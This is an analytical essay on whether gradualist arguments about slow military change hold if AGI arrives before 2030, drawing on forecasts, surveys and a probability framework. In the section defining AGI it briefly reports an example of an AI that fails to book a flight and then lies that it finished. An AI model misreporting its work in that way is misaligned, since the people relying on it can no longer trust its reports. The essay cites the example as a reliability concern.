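# Does the Case for Slow Military Change from AI Hold If AGI Arrives Before 2030?

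## Gradualism about military AI and the two questions inside the dispute

Gradualism about military AI is the view that artificial intelligence will change military power over many years, at a pace that depends more on organizations and industry than on the technology. Many defense analysts hold this view. Many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI instead think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, could shift the military balance between great powers within months or a few years of its arrival.

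The same disagreement exists about AI in general, and both sides contributed to Asterisk's 2025 essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The scenario "AI 2027" forecasts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up around the time AI automates AI research. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts gradual, year-on-year improvement like that of earlier technologies. The military dispute has an added difficulty because great powers seldom fight each other, so nobody finds out quickly whether a new system has changed the balance between them.

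### Why gradualists expect slow change

Gradualists rely mainly on three arguments, which concern adoption, integration and production. Adoption is a military's decision to buy, authorize and use a technology, and gradualists expect budgets, rules and habit to delay it. Integration is the work of fitting an adopted technology to existing weapons, data, doctrine, training and people, and much of it starts only after the purchase. Production is making physical weapons and their parts in quantity, which takes factories, materials and workers as well as good designs.

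A small attack drone shows all three. Suppose a company demonstrates software that lets the drone steer itself to a target after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Before any brigade can adopt it, an office must write a requirement, legislators must fund it, testers must find out how often it picks the wrong vehicle, and commanders and lawyers must settle who may switch the function on. Once the army owns the drones, it must integrate them with friendly helicopters in the same airspace, older networks that supply target data, and drills that soldiers learned without them. A long war would also consume drones in very large numbers, and somebody has to make a motor, a battery, a camera and a warhead for each one. On the gradualist view, most of these delays would remain even with better software.

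*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), the fullest recent account of these delays, also uses drones as its case study. It lists eight bottlenecks: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing and evaluation requirements, integration complexities and oversight constraints. Culture, bureaucracy, politics, testing and oversight mostly slow adoption. Industrial challenges affect production, and integration is listed separately. Technical problems are harder to classify. They also warrant some suspicion as a reason to expect slow change, because a much more capable AI would address them most directly. A forecast that relies on them partly assumes that AI will stay limited.

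Steckler drew on service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with experts in the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defense technology industry and academia, according to GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Such testimony is good evidence of where delays arise today, but weaker evidence of how long each delay would last if the people doing the paperwork, testing and engineering had AGI to help them.

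Even on this account, the delays are not fixed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which published Steckler's paper, summarizes the barriers as wide-ranging in peacetime and in limited wars. A total war with a peer such as China would lower most of them, because political will would bring more research money, quicker reviews and support at every level of command. Some technical and industrial problems would remain. Part of the gradualist case therefore depends on governments not believing that their survival is at stake, and it is unclear whether they would see a rival's AGI as that kind of threat.

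Adoption and integration are different problems, though they are easy to confuse because both happen inside the same bureaucracy. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, separates the challenge of acquiring AI for places where communications fail from that of building troops' trust in it and their ability to use it responsibly. An August 2026 article in the defense magazine War on the Rocks makes the same distinction about the Pentagon's recent record. Over 18 months, the department cleared away many barriers to AI adoption that it could remove without a change in the law. The article calls that work necessary but insufficient, because competition depends more on how broadly a military integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first.

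### Why others expect fast change

People who expect fast change start from AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from the boldest members of this camp and calls their position the "dominance doctrine". They expect that AI systems will at some point do most or all of the work of improving AI. Human researchers would then no longer limit progress, each improvement would speed up the next, and a small lead would grow instead of shrinking as it would have before. Before long the leader would have superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, while its rival would have AI closer to human level. The leader would use its superintelligence to develop weapons and defenses that the rival could not match.

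Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this case at book length in 2024. In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive and that militaries without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years.

On this view, faster research leads to military power because much of military strength starts with solving technical problems, such as how to break into a network, track a missile, or coordinate thousands of drones. The examples that Amadori and colleagues gather include cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, massed drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, and missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. A cyberattack needs computers and access to the target, but swarms and interceptors have to be manufactured. Some holders of the view therefore add a further step,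 an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more factories and more robots, and physical output grows very quickly. If that step fails or comes late, the leader could still launch cyberattacks but would have to wait for much of the rest.

Amadori and colleagues map these opinions but do not test them. The dominance doctrine is also much stronger than the fast-change view requires. It ends in a decisive military advantage, meaning the ability to defeat a rival great power, including its nuclear forces, with losses the winner would accept. AGI could shift the balance sharply and still leave both sides far short of that. The political scientist James Fearon takes roughly this position in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He accepts that AGI might give a state massive economic and conventional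 military advantages, but denies that such a state could safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Nobody can rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and cut its systems off from outside networks. Rivals' responses are therefore a source of resistance separate from adoption, integration and production.

Specialists in military innovation are often less sure than either camp. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, host Jordan Schneider says technology executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei see AGI as a Manhattan Project-type moment, after which war will never be the same. The political scientist Michael Horowitz begins his reply by stressing the uncertainty about how advances in frontier AI will shape national power.

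### Two questions and four combinations of answers

In *The AI Trilemma*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, Sebastian Mallaby described two rival positions. The first is that whoever pulls far enough ahead in AI has won, and it is "game over". The second is that getting a model into use in an army, a ministry or a company involves so much friction that having the best model on a laboratory's server "isn't the whole enchilada". Neither position, stated this way, includes a date, so someone could hold either one and expect AGI next year or in 2050.

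So the dispute contains a question about timing (when will AGI arrive?) and a question about effect (what could a state do militarily once it has AGI?). If we divide arrival dates at 2030 and measure "fast" and "slow" military change from the day AGI arrives, the answers combine in four ways.

| When AGI arrives | Military change after that | What the person expects to see |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | Fast | The balance between great powers shifts by the early 2030s |
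| Before 2030 | Slow | AGI exists for years while armed forces change little |
| 2030 or later | Fast | Modest change for some years or decades, then an abrupt shift |
| 2030 or later | Slow | Modest change before AGI and after it |

Aschenbrenner belongs in the top row because he wrote that AGI could arrive as early as 2027. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, belongs in the bottom row. It argues that superintelligence is probably not imminent, and that even transformative models would spread as electricity did, over decades and through the work of thousands of people.

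The middle rows, such as early AGI with slow military change, get less attention, though there is nothing odd about them. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Fearon, forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. A reader could accept that forecast, count that capability as close enough to AGI, and also accept most of Steckler's bottlenecks, which concern offices, habits and factories. Kahl and Mitre come close to making this argument in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They describe at least five AI races between the United States and China, and treat the race to innovate as separate from the race to bring AI into national security organizations, so a country could win one and lose the other.

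Expecting AGI to arrive late but change militaries quickly is just as coherent. Someone may think that present methods will stall and AGI will arrive in the 2040s, yet still expect the first state to build it to move far ahead of its rivals within a year or two. The delay might make the change faster, since armies may by then own many more robots and networked weapons that an AGI could direct. This person's military forecasts for the years before AGI could match a gradualist's, so agreement about the next few years is little evidence that two people agree on what AGI would do.

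### Evidence for one question, offered as an answer to the other

The distinction matters because people often mix the two questions. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, for example, makes a substantive argument about each. On timing, it cites the shallow reasoning of 2025's language models, their lack of continual learning, and the seemingly modest advance of GPT-5. On effect, it cites the slow spread of electricity and the combustion engine. It then draws on both arguments to advise Washington to treat competition with China as a marathon and not a sprint.

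If AGI arrives in 2028, the observations about GPT-5 will no longer support the essay's advice, however accurate they were in 2025. Only the history of electricity will still support it, and that may be enough. But a reader who was persuaded by the GPT-5 observations has no reason yet to be confident in the marathon, and the essay does not separate the two arguments clearly enough to show how much its advice depends on each.

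People on the other side can make the same mistake just as easily. Aschenbrenner's manuscript, as Lawfare summarized it, combines a forecast of AGI as soon as 2027 with a claim that reaching superintelligence first would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Every new sign of rapid AI progress supports the forecast, but it gives much less support to the military claim, which also depends on premises about weapons, factories and nuclear forces that a better score on a reasoning test has no bearing on.

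Evidence about AI's military effect can also mislead if it comes from a narrow case. The War on the Rocks article reports that one campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and that Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program, now puts its pace at as many as 5,000 targets in a single day. These figures count against any claim that armed forces always absorb AI slowly. But they concern one well-established program doing one job, so they don't show how fast a whole force could change, and they have no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

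Even attempts to classify positions in the debate can combine the two questions. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with a "replacement doctrine", whose holders expect AI to take over many human tasks without giving any one state the means to prevail over all others. They say these holders also expect slower AI progress. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 but little military change by 2030 therefore fits neither doctrine well.

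*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, aims to channel "polarized debates" into work on concrete strategies. It proposes two goals that depend on each other: conditions in which humans living alongside AI keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture stable enough to let anyone build those conditions. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper for a research center at Fudan University, describes the opposing camps as those who insist on rapid AI advancement and those who see AI as an existential threat. Yuan also highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China share an interest in keeping their capacity for self-determination.

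The dispute over whether to hurry is separate from the dispute over how fast military power would change, and people who agree on one can disagree on the other. Shared goals of the kind Predd and colleagues propose might make the debate less heated, but they would not help a defense ministry work out how many years it has.

The time available for gradual military change depends partly on when AGI arrives and partly on what follows. Planners routinely hold the arrival date fixed and study what follows. In the exercises behind *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), RAND gives participants a scenario on the path to transformative AI and asks them how the United States should respond. Participants can work through the scenario without predicting that it will happen.

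Assuming AGI arrives before 2030, which gradualist arguments still hold, for how long, and which depended on AGI arriving late? An argument holds until a given date if, even with AGI, it gives good reason to think that the military balance will not have shifted by then. The arguments about adoption, integration and production need to be judged separately, as does the claim that rivals will catch up, adapt or deter, because one argument can fail while another holds. For example, an army might approve a new drone in a week but still have to wait for a factory to produce it. Each judgment also needs a date, since if AGI arrives at the start of 2028, an argument could hold easily at the end of 2029 and have failed by the end of 2032.

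## Deciding what "AGI before 2030" means

Two people who accept AGI before 2030 may have very different systems in mind. One may mean a system that can do the computer work of a competent employee, and the other a system that can outperform every weapons laboratory in the world. Accepting the second definition concedes far more about military effects, so it makes sense to choose a definition before testing any argument for gradual change.

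### Rival definitions of AGI

The least demanding definition compares AGI to a skilled remote worker, able to do whatever a competent professional could do with a computer and an internet connection. Strong AGI is more demanding. *Common Ground*, published in Asterisk, describes it as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence means AI that is well beyond the best humans. None of these definitions requires a body, so capable robots are an extra assumption under any of them.

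| What someone grants | What that settles about military effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as a skilled remote worker | AI can do the desk work behind weapons, plans and purchases | Price, speed, permission, physical work |
| Strong AGI | Expert desk work becomes fast and cheap, and the AI can learn unfamiliar jobs | Permission, access to secret data, physical work |
| Superintelligence | Research and design go beyond what any human team could manage | Factories, time for physical tests, the enemy's response |
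| Capable robots as well | Machines can do much of the physical work | How many robots exist, and how fast factories can build more |

The jam-resistant attack drone shows how much the choice of definition matters. AGI at the level of a skilled remote worker could write the guidance software, draft the requirement and review every hour of test footage, but it could not drive to the test range, mount a warhead or sign the order that lets soldiers switch the function on. The definition also does not cover price, so AGI might not add much labor. If running one copy costs as much per hour as hiring an engineer, an army with a fixed budget gains little engineering labor.

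Strong AGI removes the doubt about price and speed. Given enough chips, thousands of copies could work at once on guidance, sharing airspace with helicopters, and new drills. Each could learn the oddities of an old targeting network as quickly as a top engineer. Much of the integration work is therefore easier by assumption, but someone still has to authorize the weapon and make the motors.

A superintelligence might design a drone that no human team would have thought of, or work out that drones are the wrong weapon. But anyone who assumes superintelligence before 2030 has nearly assumed the intelligence explosion, one of the main premises of the fast-change view. Even then, the military result would still be uncertain, because a superintelligence might study the available sensors and conclude that they can't track all of a rival's submarines. Defining superintelligence as AI that could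 defeat any army would remove this uncertainty, but only by assuming the military result in advance.

"Capable robots" implies both that AI can control a machine well enough for factory and field work and that enough such machines exist. A software advance could provide the control very quickly, but somebody would still have to build the machines. Without robots, AGI could still direct human workers, so a robot shortage would slow physical work without stopping it.

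The most useful starting assumption is AGI at about the level of the remote worker, without capable robots. A gradualist argument that fails for this system will usually fail for a stronger one too. The claim that rivals will catch up may be an exception, because the rival might also have the stronger system. If an argument holds, it is then worth testing against strong AGI.

Working "at least as well as skilled humans" has to include reliability. *Common Ground* points out that an AI can do a task well on average and still do far worse than any human in the worst case. Its example is an AI that gets distracted while booking a flight to Paris, fails, and then lies that it finished. A travel agent who regularly did this would not count as skilled, so AGI in the sense used here must be about as dependable as a good professional. Granting AGI therefore removes the objection that AI is too erratic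 for military use, but not the objection that testers need time to find out whether a particular system is erratic.

### "Super intelligence" in US government documents

The word "superintelligence" now needs extra care in American sources. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Croxton (2026) observed in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a technical term with its own meaning.

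The change left the word's legal meaning unsettled. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. According to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged in the meantime. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI" in early December.

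A Pentagon announcement about a "super intelligence" program may therefore concern software that sorts maintenance records. It is not evidence that anyone has built superintelligence in the older sense, and counting such programs would not measure progress toward it. Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term "more aspirational than accurate".

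### What both sides conceded in 2025

The *Common Ground* essay, from November 2025, contains what looks like a large concession by prominent gradualists. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants from both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. It began as a draft by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini and was revised by the "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" teams until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

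They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as normal. The reason for expecting AI to be normal before strong AGI is that when it automates one task, the workers who did it switch to another, and whatever AI cannot yet do becomes the new bottleneck. Total progress speeds up, but not dramatically, and industries hand over work slowly as they come to trust the systems and build what they need to use them.

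Strong AGI would break this mechanism, because it would be better than the displaced humans at moving to the next task. So the authors also agreed that if strong AGI is "developed and deployed" within the next decade, things would not be normal at all.

They also agreed on several other points that bear on military use. They thought AI might match or beat expert humans by 2027 or 2028 on all the capability benchmarks that leading developers then cited, but might still be unusable in 2029 in settings that demand very high assurance. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They all opposed giving the AI systems of the time autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons. They disagreed about what would happen after the next few years. Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the "AI 2027"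 team expected the reliability problems to go away, plausibly within five years and probably within ten.

Kapoor and Narayanan can concede so much about early strong AGI because they define AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They think nobody will produce strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by training ever larger language models, because the system must also learn from a feedback loop with the real world, and that loop limits the pace. In air defense, this would mean that an AI could not match the best crews until it had worked with real radars and operators and faced realistic attacks.

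On this definition, strong AGI within a decade would mean that the feedback loop had run much faster than they think it can. They accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful, though their theory predicts that this will not happen. Their concession is not a forecast of how quickly institutions would respond to a finished AGI that came out of a laboratory, since they do not believe in such a thing.

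The concession that early strong AGI would end normality applies only to AGI that people have deployed as well as developed, so it does not rule out a normal decade for an army. A defense gradualist can grant that the system is running in a company's data center and deny that the force will be using it by a given date. Civilian use would not show that the military has AGI either. On the joint-property view, the same model might qualify as AGI at an insurance company, where it has millions of past cases to learn from, but not in a submarine squadron, whose data are secret and whose battles are very rare.

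I think this reply works, but it rules out some other arguments. Once gradualists grant strong AGI in the data center, they can no longer argue that it would be slow to learn the military's work, because learning unfamiliar work is part of the definition. They have to point to something else that keeps AGI out of the military or limits its effect there, such as missing legal authority, closed networks, a shortage of factories or an enemy who adapts. They also cannot grant AGI and later object that a system outside the force is not really AGI, since that withdraws the assumption. To avoid this problem, it is better to define AGI by what the system could do if given the accounts, documents and colleagues that a new employee would get. Whether an army does give it those things is then a separate question, which the adoption argument can address.

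Even a full concession would not be enough to establish the fast-change view, because two great powers could both go through a clearly abnormal upheaval and end up about as strong relative to each other as before.

### The window and the test case

AGI "before 2030" could mean early 2027, which would give armed forces almost three years to use it before 2030, or December 2029, which would give them only weeks. In the second case, a prediction that the military balance would be unchanged on 1 January 2030 would almost certainly be right, but it would show nothing about how armies respond to AGI. The window that matters is the time between AGI's arrival and the date at which we judge its military effect.

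To keep the window fixed, we use a single test case in which AGI arrives on 1 January 2028. We judge its military effect at the end of 2029, after 24 months, and again at the end of 2032, after 60 months. We use two dates because a new factory, for example, might be half built at the end of 2029 but have been delivering weapons for years by the end of 2032.

Here, AGI arrives when a developer has a working system, whether or not any soldier can use it. Counting from the military's first use would leave out the delay before that use and make armed forces look faster to adopt AI than they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly distinguishes the time until an AI system has some capability from the time until it has some impact in the physical world.

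In practice, the start date will be less clear than in the test case. Michael Horowitz doubts that there will be a single AGI moment. A developer might also keep its system secret for a while, which *Common Ground* says would be dangerous if AI were improving rapidly at the time. A defense ministry that learned of AGI six months late would have lost a quarter of the 24-month window but only a tenth of the 60-month one, so judgments about the end of 2029 are more sensitive to how we date AGI's arrival.

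Readers can apply the same window lengths to other arrival dates, with some caution. If AGI came in December 2029, the 24-month judgment would fall in December 2031. Armies would by then have had nearly two more years to buy drones, sensors and computers that an AGI could use, so 24 months might bring more change than in the test case.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

None of this requires AGI to arrive before 2030. Forecasters' views on how seriously to take that possibility have changed a lot.

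When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were later, at 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. By the *Common Ground* essay in November 2025, the medians had moved back to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

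The forecasts moved earlier in 2026. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, but a much larger change followed less than three months later.

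The main cause was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

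They now forecast two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will likely arrive in 2027. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give this a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in both forecasts.

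Top-expert-dominating AI is a higher bar than the skilled remote worker and fairly close to strong AGI, so forecasts for it are roughly comparable with the 2025 forecasts for strong AGI. Authors who in 2025 put even odds of strong AGI at 2030 or later now give roughly even odds of a similar system before 2028. If they are right, the test case's arrival date is close to the middle of their expectations.

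Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly on METR's estimate, which is evidence about AI automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI could do this but deny that it would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything, because AI would still need data from other fields. METR's work is not evidence about that second step. This objection is especially strong in military matters, where useful data can be secret or come only from combat. Tadepalli also counts top-expert-dominating AI as superintelligence, whereas the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reserves the word for AI much better than the best humans. A headline about superintelligence in 2027 may therefore refer to something closer to strong AGI.

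Mowshowitz is closer to the AI Futures Project but puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Recent forecasters, however, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. That is a reason not to dismiss early dates, though 18 months of progress is easier to predict than AGI.

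In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but society to change more slowly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

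Their main claim is that the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than AI's capabilities will. None of the four theses that summarize their position includes a date for AGI. They also criticize people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they argue, people should then ask whether trials can be made faster. One could fairly ask defense gradualists the same about weapons tests.

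### What national security professionals expect

Most of the forecasts above come from people who study AI for a living. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed a group closer to the gradualist side of the dispute. Their survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and received 111 completed responses from 350 invitations. Of the respondents, 87% had served or were serving in the US government, and 47% of that group had worked in the Defense Department.

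Survey respondents could give an early date, a best guess and a late date for the emergence of "AGI-like" systems, defined as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". The median best guess was 2032, with 63% expecting such systems by then and 80% by 2035. For "ASI-like" systems, with knowledge and intelligence significantly above the human level in all domains, the median was 2038, although 20 respondents thought the transition would never happen.

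The typical respondent therefore expects AGI a few years after 2030. Exact comparison is difficult because "all domains" is broader than "nearly all cognitive work", and a respondent who took "all domains" literally would give a later date. The definition also leaves out price and robots and allows for different degrees of autonomy, so a system that needs constant direction could qualify even though it would be some way short of strong AGI.

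The sample has limits too. The researchers recruited through professional networks and respondents' own suggestions, so people who already thought AI important were probably more likely to take part. All the respondents were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which published a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, supported the work. The survey closed months before METR's estimate changed other forecasts. In September, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that their respondents' timelines were close to those of professional forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, but by mid-November this was no longer true of the AI Futures Project.

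In open-ended answers about what would help or hinder the US military in integrating AI, respondents most often named a workforce that understands AI. Many named data held in separate, incompatible systems, and roughly a quarter of the answers about constraints blamed slow, outdated procurement. But the question was about AI in general, so the answers, like Steckler's interviews, are better evidence of today's obstacles than of how long those obstacles would last with AGI. A few respondents rejected the framing, and one argued that AI could improve national security capabilities whatever people believed about AGI.

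Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system: 39% were confident and 39% skeptical, with only 5% very confident. If the skeptics are right, armed forces will have done little to prepare before such a system arrives.

The median gap between AGI and superintelligence in respondents' forecasts was five years. In the test case, that would put superintelligence at about the start of 2033, just after the 60-month judgment, so armed forces would have AGI but not superintelligence for the whole window. Mowshowitz expects AI that can take over AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence or to AI that can do all white-collar work, so superintelligence could arrive well within the first 24 months. Two people who agree that AGI arrives on 1 January 2028 could therefore be judging different technologies at the end of 2032.

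## Separating the timing of AGI from its military effect

A standard formula from probability theory keeps the timing question and the effect question apart. Let A stand for the arrival of AGI before 1 January 2030, and let M stand for one great power gaining a decisive military advantage by the end of 2032. Then:

P(M) = P(A) × P(M|A) + P(not A) × P(M|not A)

P(M|A) means the probability of M if A happens. The overall chance of a decisive advantage is the sum of two products. The first is the chance that AGI arrives before 2030 times the chance of a decisive advantage if it does. The second is the chance that AGI does not arrive by then times the chance of a decisive advantage anyway. The second product covers cases such as AGI that arrives in 2031 and produces a decisive advantage within a year, or a weapons breakthrough that needs no AGI.

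P(A) is the answer to the timing question. P(M|A) is a conditional forecast, the answer to the effect question if AGI comes early. The formula holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so a gradualist can use it without conceding anything. But M is a more demanding event than the fast-change view requires, so a low P(M|A) would not refute that view. Readers more interested in smaller shifts can redefine M and put in new numbers.

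### Four analysts

The numbers below are invented. All four analysts put P(M|not A) at 0.02.

| Analyst | Chance of AGI before 2030 | Chance of M if AGI arrives before 2030 | Overall chance of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 42.6% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 3.0% |

For analyst 1, the sum is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078.

The forecasts of analysts 1 and 2 are little more than a percentage point apart, and both could agree that a decisive advantage by 2032 is unlikely, though for opposite reasons. Analyst 1 doubts that AGI will arrive in time but thinks it would be devastating if it did. Analyst 2 expects AGI soon and thinks that bureaucracy, factories and rivals would limit its military effect. If both learned that AGI would arrive before 2030, analyst 1's forecast would rise from 7.8% to 60%, and analyst 2's only from 9% to 12%. Granting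 early AGI for the sake of argument sets P(A) to 1, so we can see a disagreement that isn't visible in their overall forecasts.

Analysts 3 and 4 disagree about both the timing of AGI and its military effect, and their forecasts are 39.6 percentage points apart. If analyst 4 adopted only analyst 3's view of timing, analyst 4's forecast would rise by 6.0 points, from 3.0% to 9.0%. Adopting only analyst 3's view of the effect would raise it by 4.8 points, to 7.8%. The other 28.8 points of the gap appear only when both views change.

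This happens because the probability of AGI is multiplied by its military effect. With P(M|not A) fixed at 0.02, the formula reduces to P(M) = 0.02 + P(A) × (P(M|A) − 0.02), so an earlier date matters only to the extent that AGI would have a military effect. News that moved P(A) from 0.1 to 0.7 would add 34.8 percentage points to analyst 1's forecast and 6.0 to analyst 4's. The two may therefore differ in how alarming they find a new AI model even if they agree about what it shows.

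### Mistakes that mix the questions again

A has to mean the same thing throughout the formula. At a roundtable in the US Capitol in September 2025, speakers used several definitions of AGI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), one speaker compared it to millions of programmers limited only by computing power, and another defined it as a system that can "automate the process of automation". The first is fairly close to the skilled remote worker, while the second is close to an intelligence explosion. Someone who took a 0.7 chance of arrival from a forecast about the first, and a 0.6 chance of M from an argument about the second, would get analyst 3's 42.6%, but that figure wouldn't apply to either system.

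The choice of definition can also move the expected date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, although the two sound nearly equivalent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Their definition required AI to handle at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in desk occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Forecasters on Metaculus, using an easier standard, predicted about 2033 in early 2026. Some of that difference must be real disagreement, but nobody can tell how much until both groups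 answer the same question.

Omitting the window causes a less obvious problem. P(M|A) is an average over possible arrival dates, and an earlier arrival leaves more time before the end of 2032, so opinions about timing affect the estimate. Suppose two people agree that the chance of M is 18% if AGI arrives in 2027, 12% if it arrives in 2028 and 6% if it arrives in 2029 (again, invented numbers). One thinks the three years are equally likely and gets a P(M|A) of 12%. The other gives them chances of 10%, 20% and 70% and gets 8.4%. They disagree only about when AGI will arrive, but their estimates make it look as if they disagree about its effect. The test case removes this problem by fixing the arrival date.

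A modest military forecast is also very weak evidence that the forecaster expects AGI late. Analyst 2 reaches an overall forecast of 9.0% with a 70% chance of early AGI, but someone who put P(M|A) at 0.6 would reach the same forecast with only a 12% chance of early AGI.

Economists' forecasts show how this inference can go wrong. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the moderate scenario, AI does almost all five-day freelance programming jobs. Yet the median economist forecast annual US growth of 2.5%, compared with about 2.0% in typical official or private forecasts. A reader who saw only the growth figure might have concluded that economists expected AI progress to stall.

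### The surveys that come closest

Karger and colleagues avoided this confusion by asking for the conditional forecasts directly. They call most predictions about AI and the economy "joint forecasts" because each combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how it will spread. Their respondents gave odds on slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then forecast growth, employment and inequality under each scenario. The survey defined the scenarios by what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and a capability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, 69 economists and 52 AI experts took part between October 2025 and February 2026, along with highly accurate forecasters and members of the public.

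Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario assumes more than AGI that can do remote work, since it also includes robots that can assist in any home or factory. Even so, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% by 2030 in that scenario. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variation in economists' 2030 growth forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. So the economists' disagreement over growth came mainly from different views of AI's effect, and very little from different views of its timing.

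I would be wary of applying those percentages to the military dispute. The timing share is tiny partly because the economists expected the scenarios to differ so little, with median growth of 2.0% under slow progress and 3.3% under rapid. They resemble analyst 4, whose forecast barely changes when AGI comes sooner. The timing share would be larger in a group that included people like analyst 1. A decisive military advantage is also an extreme outcome, and a typical forecast can be moderate even when the range of possible outcomes is wide. For 2050, the economists' 80% range for annual growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%.

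No published survey appears to have asked what military effects respondents would expect if AGI arrived before a given date. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about AGI's arrival and about warfare in separate sections of their questionnaire. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* asked more than 350 people how concentrated AI capabilities would be in 2035. Because that question is tied to a calendar year, each answer combines a view of when AGI will arrive with a view of what effect it will have.

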